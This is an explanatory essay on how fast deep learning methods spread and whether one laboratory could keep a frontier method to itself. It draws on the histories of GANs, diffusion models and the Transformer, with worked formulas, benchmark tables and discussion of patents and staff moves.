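# How Fast Deep Learning Methods Spread, and Whether One Laboratory Can Keep Them to Itself

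## Methods, models and leads

In deep learning, a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots, translation services and image generators all use it. New methods have followed one another quickly since 2014, when generative adversarial networks introduced a new way to produce realistic images. The Transformer, a network design from 2017, now underlies most leading models. BERT, in 2018, showed how well one model trained on general text could handle many separate tasks. Large language models applied that idea at a much larger scale, and reasoning models, from 2024, write out long intermediate work before they answer.

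Most of these methods came from a few company laboratories, mainly Google's and OpenAI's. Other groups adopted them at very different speeds, and the companies with the best models now publish much less about their models than they did in 2019. Whether one laboratory could keep a decisive method to itself depends on exactly what it would have to keep secret.

### How developers make a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function arranged in layers. Each layer holds many simple units, or neurons, which take numbers from the layer before, combine them and pass the result on. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does with an input. In a network that recognises photographs, the first layers typically respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

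The network learns those patterns in training, without a programmer writing them in. It gives an answer to an example, an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over an enormous number of examples. The result is a file of weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

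Developers train general-purpose models in stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a vast and varied collection of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller body of data for a particular purpose, such as reading radiological images. Fine-tuning takes less compute but a good deal of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

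A developer can release a model in two ways. If it publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, alter and run it. If it keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and outsiders can only send it requests through the owner's service. The product a customer sees usually includes more than the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

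### What a method is worth

A method is a way of building or training a model, such as an architecture, a training objective or a recipe for the data. It can often be described in a ten-page paper. A model is the result of applying a method with particular data and a particular amount of compute, and a capability is something the model can do, such as write working code. The three can spread separately. A company can publish its method but withhold the weights, or sell access to a capability without explaining how it built the model. Someone who downloads open weights has the capability at once but may never learn how the developer prepared the data.

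Pilz and colleagues put the relation between methods and money into a short formal model. Let *i* be the money that a developer invests in compute, *b* the number of operations that this money buys, and *p* the performance of the finished model, meaning something directly measurable such as its error on test data. Hardware turns money into operations, *b = h(i)*, and algorithms turn operations into performance, *p = a(b)*. Together:

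*p = a(h(i))*

A new method improves the function *a*, and cheaper or faster chips improve *h*. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, including for the richest developer.

In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and the price performance of chips doubled about every two years over a similar period. Together, these rates halve the cost of a given result roughly every six and a half months. Actual prices fit this well. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At that pace, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's budget matches the leader's old result after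 a little more than two years. But by then the leader gets sixteen times as much for the same money, so the follower is still behind.

This arithmetic assumes that every developer gets each improvement at the same time, which isn't true if one keeps a method secret. Pilz and colleagues expect big spenders to discover many algorithmic advances first, because they can hire large teams of strong researchers, and to publish fewer of them as the commercial stakes rise. A leader with a private improvement in *a* has an advantage on top of its budget, and how long that advantage lasts depends on how methods reach other developers.

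### How the field publishes

Deep learning researchers usually announce a result in a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. Most use arXiv, a free repository. Conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML review the paper later, and by then other groups may have worked with the idea for months. Many authors also release code, which clarifies details that the paper left vague, and some release the trained model's weights.

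Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a notice on arXiv's blog. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those last two years (Avasthi, 2026). arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1, 2026, but it still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

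These figures do not measure the rate of breakthroughs. AI tools have made papers much easier to write. arXiv's staff complain of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who slice one study into several articles, and Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, the chair of its editorial advisory council, on the relatively small share of authors who send in many low-quality papers. Avasthi objects to the cap, arguing that some of the growth is real because a researcher with good tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. That may well be right, but the count would still not be a good measure, because it gives the Transformer paper the same weight as each of the many later papers that adjusted the design. The count also leaves out methods that companies decided not to publish, which matter most to the question of monopoly.

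### The routes by which a method spreads

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines the first four routes below. The other three have become more important since it was published.

- Open publication: the originator, or someone with its permission, makes the paper, the code or the weights public.
- Replication: another group trains a model from random starting weights with an identical architecture, and its results on the same tests differ from the original's by no more than 2%.
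- Incremental research: a group makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets something comparable or better.
- Independent discovery: two groups arrive at the same idea without learning it from each other, though they may build on the same earlier work.
- Staff moves: a researcher changes employer and brings along what he or she knows.
- Leaks: information or weights get out without the owner's consent, through an indiscretion, a theft or espionage.
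- Distillation: a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

Replication in this strict sense is rare, because a laboratory about to spend millions on a training run generally wants something better than a copy. Rethink Priorities counted one successful replication and nine models from incremental research in the two years after OpenAI's GPT-3 language model of 2020. Counting only exact copies would therefore make methods seem to spread much more slowly than they did. Independent discovery raises the opposite problem, because outsiders can mistake it for a leak. When two companies announce similar models a few months apart, outsiders seldom know who had talked to whom. Rivals also learn from the first announcement that such a model is possible.

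Staff moves matter because a written description is often not enough. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) studied tacit knowledge, which people have but do not write down, in laboratories that tried to copy a newly designed laser. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had learned a crucial part of the knowledge through personal contact. Engineers in industry depend on such contact too. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) observes that much specialised know-how is unpublished, and that the people most likely to have it are often engineers at competing firms. Training a large model requires a lot of this know-how, such as how to keep thousands of chips busy or what to do when a run becomes unstable.

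Older studies of industry give a rough idea of how long secrets normally last. Mansfield, an economist, collected data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and of the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* tracked citations instead and found longer times, most often 3.3 years for science to pass from one firm to another and 4.8 years for technology. Longer times are to be expected with this method, because Mansfield measured when a rival had the information, while a citation appears only after someone has used it and written up the work. Neither study is about AI, but by these standards a secret that lasted a year would be ordinary and one that lasted five would be unusual.

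### Three meanings of monopoly

The claim that one laboratory could monopolise frontier methods (the most capable methods at a given date) can mean three different things, and evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

A lead can mean that only one laboratory knows a method. That claim is false if even one rival knows the method, however little computing power the rival has. A dated paper or released code would show directly that a rival knows it, and documents from a lawsuit might as well. A rival model with the same abilities is weaker evidence, because the rival may have achieved them another way. Silence from rivals is very weak evidence that they do not know the method, since they may lack the chips to use it or have a model they have not announced.

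It can also mean that only one laboratory can afford to use the method, whether or not the method is secret. The relevant evidence is the price of a training run, how many organisations could pay it, and how fast it falls. Several large companies could afford to follow a fully public recipe that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a university could not. Because of the access effect, such a monopoly erodes unless the leader keeps moving on to something more expensive, as leaders have tended to do. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, according to an estimate cited by Pilz and colleagues, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

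The remaining meaning is that only one laboratory keeps the lead in capability that the method gives. This could be true even if everyone knew the method and several companies could pay for it. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary "Capability X", which appears once a model's performance passes a threshold. The largest investor reaches the threshold first and may for a while have what they call a full monopoly. A middling company reaches it later, and eventually an individual does. By then the largest investor has gone on to capabilities that nobody else has, so it can stay ahead permanently even though its monopoly on each capability is temporary.

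Testing this last claim requires results from leaders and followers on the same tests over several years, because a single comparison cannot show whether the lag is growing. Even a steady lag can become unimportant if the task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and being slightly better at it is worth almost nothing, but in financial trading a small edge can be very profitable. Market share is a poor guide to a technical lead, since customers may stay with a product out of habit or because switching is costly, long after its technical advantage has gone. Tests also cover only the models that outsiders can access, so the real lead may be longer than the measured one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out how little the public knows about systems that companies use only internally.

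For each method since 2014, we need to establish what the originator disclosed, who first matched the result, when an open version appeared, and how the method spread. The dates of the first match and the open version give the length of the lead. Once an open version appeared, others no longer had to pay for the training themselves. How much the dates can prove depends on what the originator disclosed and how the method spread. If a method spread in six months because its inventors published everything, its speed is little evidence of how long they could have kept it secret. It would be much stronger evidence against monopoly if others matched a result within six months even though its originator had tried to hide it.

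## Generative adversarial networks, 2014

Nobody tried to keep generative adversarial networks (GANs) secret. Ian Goodfellow, then at the University of Montreal, recalls in the interview *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025) that he had the idea about two weeks before the deadline for the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). In June 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) posted *Generative Adversarial Nets* online with their code and the settings they used. GANs therefore show how fast a method can improve and spread without secrecy, and what can end its lead.

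### Two networks in a game

A GAN consists of two neural networks that train together. The generator, *G*, turns a list of random numbers, *z*, into an image. The discriminator, *D*, takes an image, *x*, and gives the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. One round of training goes like this:

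1. The generator turns a batch of random inputs into images.
2. The training program draws a batch of real images of the same size.
3. It adjusts the discriminator's weights so that *D* gives higher values for the real images and lower ones for the generated images.
4. It draws new random inputs and adjusts the generator's weights so that *D* gives higher values for what *G* produces.

In the last step, the error signal passes backwards through the discriminator and shows how each pixel would have to change to look more real. The generator learns only from this signal and never receives a real image directly. In symbols, *G* minimises and *D* maximises the same quantity:

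*V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]*

*E* means an average, taken over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second.

Suppose the generator stays fixed for a moment. Let *p_data(x)* be the density of real images at *x*, meaning roughly how common such images are, and *p_g(x)* the density of generated ones. The contribution of *x* to *V* is *p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D)*. An expression of the form *a log y + b log(1 − y)* is largest at *y = a/(a + b)*, so the best possible discriminator is

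*D\*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))*

If the data density at some point is 0.6 and the generator's is 0.2, the best discriminator gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The generator produces too few images of this kind, and training pushes it to make more. If its density there rises to 0.6, the best discriminator gives 0.5. When the two densities match everywhere, *D\** is 0.5 everywhere and *V* is −log 4, its lowest possible value against the best discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that only a perfect copy of the data distribution reaches this minimum. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and neither condition holds in real training.

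The first results were modest. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the GAN scored 225 on an estimate of likelihood, against 214 for the best of three older methods. It came second on a set of faces. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim their images were better than those of existing methods.

### Instability and mode collapse

Most neural networks train by reducing a single error. In a GAN, each network's error also depends on the other network's weights, which its own updates cannot change, so a step that helps one network can undo the other's progress. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) therefore describes training as a game rather than an optimisation problem. The two networks may keep changing in response to each other without converging.

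A common failure occurs when the discriminator is too good. Early in training, generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The term *log(1 − D(G(z)))* then becomes almost flat, so the generator gets hardly any signal about how to change. The 2014 paper proposed a partial remedy, training the generator to maximise *log D(G(z))* instead. This "non-saturating" loss has the same solution but gives a much stronger signal at the start.

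The other well-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. If the discriminator is held fixed, the generator scores best by repeating whatever the discriminator rates highest. A GAN trained on all ten digits might produce only convincing 1s. The discriminator then learns to reject 1s, the generator switches to 7s, and it may never cover all ten. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario".

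### Four years of successors

The 2014 paper ended with a list of possible extensions. Within five months, Mehdi Mirza, a co-author, had carried out the first with Simon Osindero in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). They gave both networks a label as an extra input, so a user could ask for a particular kind of image.

Larger images were harder to generate. In November 2015, Radford, Metz and Chintala described DCGAN, a design that was stable to train in most settings, in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. They had found it through "extensive model exploration", and much of the paper is practical advice. The usual learning rate of 0.001 was too high, but 0.0002 worked, and lowering a setting called momentum from 0.9 to 0.5 stopped the training from oscillating. A company could easily have left such details out of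 a paper, but the three researchers published them. They also thanked Goodfellow for advice. DCGAN produced plausible images of bedrooms at 64 by 64 pixels, though part of the network sometimes still collapsed in long training runs.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) addressed the cause of the vanishing signal. The original GAN in effect measures the difference between real and generated data with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If all the real data lie on a vertical line and all the generated data on a parallel line at distance *θ*, this divergence is log 2 at every distance except zero, so the generator gets no signal that moving its line closer is an improvement. The paper replaced this measure with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move one heap of probability onto the other. In the example, this distance is *|θ|*, which shrinks as the generated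 line moves closer.

Their version required a discriminator whose output never changes too steeply, and they enforced this by clipping its weights to a small range. They called this "a clearly terrible way" to do it and asked others to find a better one. About three months later, in April 2017, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), including Arjovsky, replaced clipping with a penalty on steep slopes in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. This variant is known as WGAN-GP.

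That October, Karras, Aila and colleagues used the WGAN-GP loss to generate images of 1024 by 1024 pixels (*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, 2017). They began training at 4 by 4 pixels and gradually added layers for higher resolutions, so the networks learned the overall shape of a face before details such as pores. This also made training two to six times faster.

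Researchers usually score image generators by Fréchet inception distance (FID). They run real and generated images through a trained image classifier and compare the average and spread of its internal features for the two sets, with a lower score being better. In September 2018, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which cut the best FID on ImageNet photographs from 18.65 to 7.4. Much of the improvement came from using two to four times as many parameters and eight times as many images in each training step. Training was still unstable, and the researchers used copies of the model saved shortly before it collapsed.

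In December 2018, *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which changed how the random input enters the generator. An extra network first converts this input into "styles", which control each layer separately. A user could combine the pose and face shape of one generated portrait with the colours of another.

Work passed easily between universities and companies in these years. Radford and Metz worked at a small company, indico, and Chintala at Facebook. Arjovsky was at New York University's Courant Institute while his co-authors were at Facebook, and Gulrajani's group was mostly in Montreal. Brock did the BigGAN work at DeepMind while he was a student at Heriot-Watt University. The progressive-growing team worked at the chip maker NVIDIA, and one member was also at Aalto University. Goodfellow had moved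 to OpenAI by December 2016, according to the slides of his tutorial, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Goodfellow, 2016). Both NVIDIA teams released code and trained networks, and DeepMind released BigGAN's code and generator weights.

But money was starting to matter. Radford and colleagues thanked NVIDIA for donating one graphics card. Three years later, Brock and colleagues trained each model on 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialised chips. Far fewer groups could have developed this method than could read about it.

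### Many papers, less progress

By 2017 researchers had proposed many new GAN losses (the formulas that training minimises), and most papers reported an improvement. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues at Google Brain tested whether these improvements were real. They compared seven GAN losses, two of them from the 2014 paper, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older type of image generator. Nearly all the GANs had the same network design. For each model and each of four data sets, they tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings, such as learning rate, that people choose before training. They then retrained the best version 50 times from different random starting weights. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor of the time.

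The table gives the mean FID of each model at its best settings.

| Model | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, minimax loss | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Original GAN, non-saturating loss | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
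| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most models reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that no loss consistently beat the non-saturating loss from 2014. WGAN-GP, for example, was the best on faces and the worst of the GANs on digits. They also found that a "bad" loss could beat a "good" one if it had a larger tuning budget.

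The paper's results are slightly more favorable to the newer losses than that summary suggests. The Wasserstein GAN had a better mean score than the non-saturating GAN on all four data sets. The margin on digits was a tenth of a point, well within the variation between runs, but on faces it was almost 14 points. Still, three years of work on losses had produced much less improvement than the number of papers suggested, and some of the reported gains must have come from researchers tuning their own method harder than its rivals.

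The StyleGAN paper contains similar evidence. Karras and colleagues first retuned the older progressive design, trained it for longer and changed how it resized images. On one set of faces, these changes lowered FID from 7.79 to 6.11. The complete new design lowered it to 5.17, so nearly two thirds of the improvement came from changes to the older design. Later reviewers also found GAN comparisons hard to trust. Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, complained of the many "tricks" needed to train GANs and of problems in reproducing results. *StudioGAN* (2022), a software library that can rebuild 30 existing GANs, listed common practices that had made evaluations unfair.

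Better network designs and larger models did improve GANs a great deal, but Lucic and colleagues could not measure those gains because they held the network design fixed and used small images. Generated faces went from blurry thumbnails to megapixel portraits in about three years. Still, a laboratory that had kept one of the new losses secret in 2017 would not have had much of a lead, because a rival could have made up most of the difference with more tuning.

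### The dispute over priority

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2019) argues that GANs are a special case of his 1990 method, "artificial curiosity". In it, one network generates outputs and a second predicts their effects, with one minimising the function that the other maximises. The method becomes a GAN when the effect is defined as 1 for outputs that belong to a given set, such as real images, and 0 for all others. Schmidhuber also credits Olli Niemitalo, who self-published a version of the idea in 2010.

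The disagreement became public at Goodfellow's tutorial in 2016. Goodfellow's written answer, which Schmidhuber quotes, is in the conference version of the 2014 paper and addresses a different method of Schmidhuber's from the 1990s, predictability minimisation. In that method, one network encodes data while another tries to predict parts of the code from the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that competition is the whole of a GAN's training but only supplements another task in predictability minimisation, and that the older method is not a minimax game. Schmidhuber objects that it is one, since the encoder maximises exactly what the predictor minimises. He seems to be right on that point, but the argument about supplementing another task is separate, and the image generators described above grew out of the Montreal paper.

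Who deserves the credit matters little to whether one laboratory could have kept the method to itself. If Schmidhuber is even partly right, the central idea had been in print for more than twenty years, and secrecy in Montreal would have protected it only until someone else saw how to use it.

### How diffusion models took over

The method that replaced GANs for most image generation had also been public for years. Diffusion models date from 2015, and Radford and colleagues mentioned them that same year as one of several rival approaches. As *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* (2022) explains, the method starts by ruining real images with noise in many small steps:

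*x_t = √α_t · x_(t−1) + √(1 − α_t) · noise*

With *α_t* at 0.99, each step keeps 99.5% of every pixel's value and adds a little random noise. After enough steps, only noise is left. A network learns to reverse a single step. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and applies the reverse step repeatedly. It trains without an opposing network, so it avoids the instability of the two-player game.

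Diffusion models generate images more slowly than GANs. In June 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel got good results with diffusion in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), using public research funds and chips lent by Google, but their model needed 1,000 passes through the network for each image, while a GAN needs one. In May 2021, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021), from OpenAI, improved the network design and used a separate classifier to steer each image towards its intended category. The resulting model's FID on ImageNet was 2.97 at the resolution where BigGAN had first scored 7.4. It matched a later, stronger BigGAN with as few as 25 passes, and its images covered more of the variety in the data. Dhariwal and Nichol also released their code.

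If DeepMind had kept every detail of BigGAN secret in 2018, the secret would have lost most of its value within three years, because rivals could by then get better images with diffusion models. A lead in a method can therefore end even if nobody leaks or copies the method. This only partly protects against monopoly, because the leader may also find the next method and keep it secret. The people who developed diffusion models published at each stage, which let everyone surpass GANs.

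GANs may also have lost more ground than they deserved to. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) compared a strong GAN with a diffusion model of similar quality and found that the diffusion model had about four times as many parameters and usually took longer to produce an image. In January 2025, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues returned to the old problem of stability in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* Their model, R3GAN, uses a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one instead of judging it alone, and penalises steep slopes in the discriminator on both real and generated images. On a test with 1,000 distinct kinds of image, this loss recovered all 1,000, while the classic loss with the same penalties recovered 693.

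Because training was stable, Huang and colleagues could drop most of StyleGAN's tricks and use a modern network design. On faces at 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN's successor, StyleGAN2, and 4.98 for a diffusion model that needed 200 passes through its network per image. Researchers had published the main components of the new loss by 2018, so anyone could have combined them in the more than six years before Huang and colleagues did. By the time R3GAN appeared, most of the field had moved on to diffusion.

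R3GAN has not made GANs the leading method again. Huang and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet above 64 by 64 pixels or on generating images from text, the task that made diffusion models famous, and its images were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models. It does have smaller uses, however. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to generate synthetic pictures of embryos, since real ones are scarce.

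## The Transformer, 2017

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the Transformer in June 2017 as a design for machine translation. Google applied for a patent and had a head start in using the design, but neither kept rivals out. Later measurements suggest that the amount of compute the Transformer saves depends heavily on how much compute a developer already has.

### Recurrent networks and attention

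Before 2017 most neural translation programs used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. After each word, *x_t*, the network updates a list of numbers called the hidden state:

*h_t = f(x_t, h_(t−1))*

One network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. A second, the decoder, produced the translation from that vector. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a popular type of recurrent network, had extra parts that helped it retain information over many steps. Even so, the encoder had to fit a fifty-word sentence into a vector of the same length as it used for a five-word sentence, and the translations of long sentences were poor.

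Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) removed this bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their encoder kept a separate vector, *h_j*, for each source word. Before producing output word *i*, the decoder took a new weighted average of these vectors:

*c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j*

The weight *α_ij* is large when source word *j* matters for output word *i*. This weighting is called attention, and the network learns it during training. When translating "the man" into French, for example, the model put weight on both English words when it chose the article, because "the" can become *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'* depending on the noun.

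On an English–French test, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. BLEU measures how much a program's output overlaps with human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. After longer training, the model scored 36.15 on sentences without unknown words, slightly above the 35.63 of a conventional phrase-based system. But its encoder and decoder were still recurrent, so it had to process the words of each sentence in order.

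### Scaled dot-product attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. In each layer of a Transformer, every token (a word or part of a word) draws information directly from the other tokens in the sentence. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three sets of learned weights to get three new vectors. The query represents the information that would be useful for this token, the key represents what the token has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the calculation is

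*Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V*

where *d_k* is the length of each key. Uszkoreit (2017), one of the eight, explains the idea in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", in which "river" settles the meaning of "bank". Take only the tokens "the", "river" and "bank", with invented vectors and *d_k* = 4. The layer updates "bank" as follows:

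1. It multiplies the query of "bank", (1, 1, 1, 1), with each key, number by number, and adds up the products. If the keys are (0, 0, 0, 0) for "the", (1, 1, 1, 1) for "river" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "bank", the scores are 0, 4 and 2.
2. It divides the scores by √4 = 2, which gives 0, 2 and 1.
3. It applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and they add up to 1.
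4. It averages the values with these weights. Suppose the first number in a value stands for money and the second for water, and the values are (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The result is (0.24, 1.58).

The value of "bank" was evenly balanced between money and water, but its new vector leans heavily towards water. In a real model, training produces the numbers, and nobody assigns meanings to them.

The division in step 2 keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. Without it, "river" would get 0.87 instead of 0.67. Longer keys would make the weights even more extreme, because the dot product of two random vectors typically grows with √*d_k*, which is 8 for the 64-number keys that Vaswani and colleagues used. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where it is almost flat, which leaves hardly any signal for training. GAN generators had a similar problem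 when the discriminator was too good.

The original Transformer ran eight of these calculations, or heads, side by side in each attention layer, so that different heads could pick up different relationships. A version with one head scored 0.9 BLEU lower. Since attention by itself ignores word order, the model also added a pattern of numbers to each token's vector to mark the token's position.

### Why it suits parallel hardware

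A recurrent network cannot process the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth. Graphics processors (GPUs) get their speed from doing thousands of operations at once, so a recurrent network leaves much of the chip idle. In a Transformer, the product *QKᵀ* compares all pairs of tokens in one matrix multiplication, which is the kind of work GPUs do best. The decoder can also train on all positions at once, because the correct translation is already available. A mask sets the scores for later words to minus infinity so that the model cannot use the words it has to predict. After training, the decoder still has to generate one token at a time.

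Self-attention can also take less arithmetic than recurrence. For a sentence of *n* tokens with vectors of length *d*, a self-attention layer needs on the order of *n²d* operations, while a recurrent layer needs *nd²*. With 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for recurrence. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and beyond that self-attention needs more. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the work of comparing its tokens, so very long documents have taken a lot of computation to process.

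The design took a lot of engineering. According to Neuron Makers, an online history of AI, Noam Shazeer rewrote large parts of the group's code to use the chips more efficiently, and within weeks the model beat Google's best translation systems. The team then kept removing components, including the recurrence, and found each time that quality held or improved.

### The translation results

The table gives the main scores and training compute from *Attention Is All You Need*. GNMT was a recurrent system from Google, and ConvS2S used convolutions, which combine neighbouring words. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models.

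| Model | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | German training compute (FLOP) | French training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

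The savings were less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. In German, the big Transformer used as much compute as GNMT and more than twice as much as a single ConvS2S model, though it scored much higher than either. The base model is the better evidence of efficiency there, since it beat every earlier ensemble with about a third of ConvS2S's compute. In French, the base model scored below its rivals, but the big one beat the best ensemble with about a fiftieth of the compute. (One passage of the paper gives its French score as 41.0 instead of 41.8.)

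The base Transformer trained in 12 hours and the big one in three and a half days, both on a single machine with eight GPUs. Many university groups could have afforded to repeat the experiment, so for a short time they could have trained the most advanced Transformers. GPT-4, six years later, took more than 400,000 times as much compute as the big Transformer.

### What Google did with the method

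Google released nearly everything an outsider needed to train a Transformer. The paper gave the network's dimensions, the learning-rate formula and the other training settings. The code was in Tensor2Tensor, a library Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez had worked on, which had greatly sped up the team's own research. In August 2017 Uszkoreit invited readers to download it and train their own models with "just a few commands". The library also gave outsiders practical know-how that would not have fitted into a paper.

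Google was slower to use the Transformer in its own products. In his post, Uszkoreit contrasts it with "the current Google Translate model", which made pronoun mistakes that the Transformer avoided. Google later used the design in its search engine with BERT.

Google had also filed for a patent on May 23, 2017, about three weeks before the paper appeared. One resulting patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), lists all eight authors as inventors. It describes a system with an attention-based encoder and decoder, and suggests uses from speech recognition to medical diagnosis.

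OpenAI released its first GPT in 2018, about a year after Google's Transformer paper. DevPulse's *Attention Is All You Need*, a blog post named after the paper, describes GPT as a Transformer trained on raw text to predict the next word. OpenAI used Google's method for a different purpose, so this was incremental research, not replication.

### Where the eight authors went

All eight authors eventually left Google. Neuron Makers' *Part V · The Transformer* lists the companies they founded or joined:

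- Illia Polosukhin left in early 2017, before the paper appeared, and co-founded NEAR, which built a blockchain platform.
- Aidan Gomez, an intern when the team wrote the paper, left in 2019 and co-founded Cohere, a developer of language models.
- Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021.
- Noam Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI.
- Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar co-founded Adept and later Essential AI.
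- Jakob Uszkoreit co-founded Inceptive, a biotechnology company.
- Llion Jones, the last to leave, co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo.

The Transformer spread beyond Google through open publication, not because these people left. OpenAI built the first GPT without any of the eight, three years before Kaiser joined. Their departures probably helped later companies, which gained researchers with years of experience in training such models, but the method had spread well before then.

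### Why the patent and the head start failed

A patent's owner has to publish a description of the invention, so a patent keeps a method exclusive only if the owner can and will stop others from using it. Google's patent may have been too narrow for that. A contributor to the online discussion *Is the current legal situation with patents different?* argues that it covered only models with both an encoder and a decoder, while OpenAI's GPT-2 used only a decoder. BERT used only an encoder. Google later obtained patents on decoder-only Transformers, but the first came in January 2023, according to the patent listing for *Ryan Sepassi*, one of its inventors. By then GPT models had been in use for more than four years.

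Scope cannot be the whole explanation, because rivals kept building decoder-only models after 2023. A contributor to the forum thread *What's the point of google sharing how their AI works* offers a more general reason, comparing patents to nuclear weapons. Large technology companies infringe many of one another's patents, so any that sues can expect to be sued back. On this view, Google wanted the patent mainly as protection against other companies' lawsuits. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits what happened. Infringement would also be hard to prove against a company that does not disclose its model's design.

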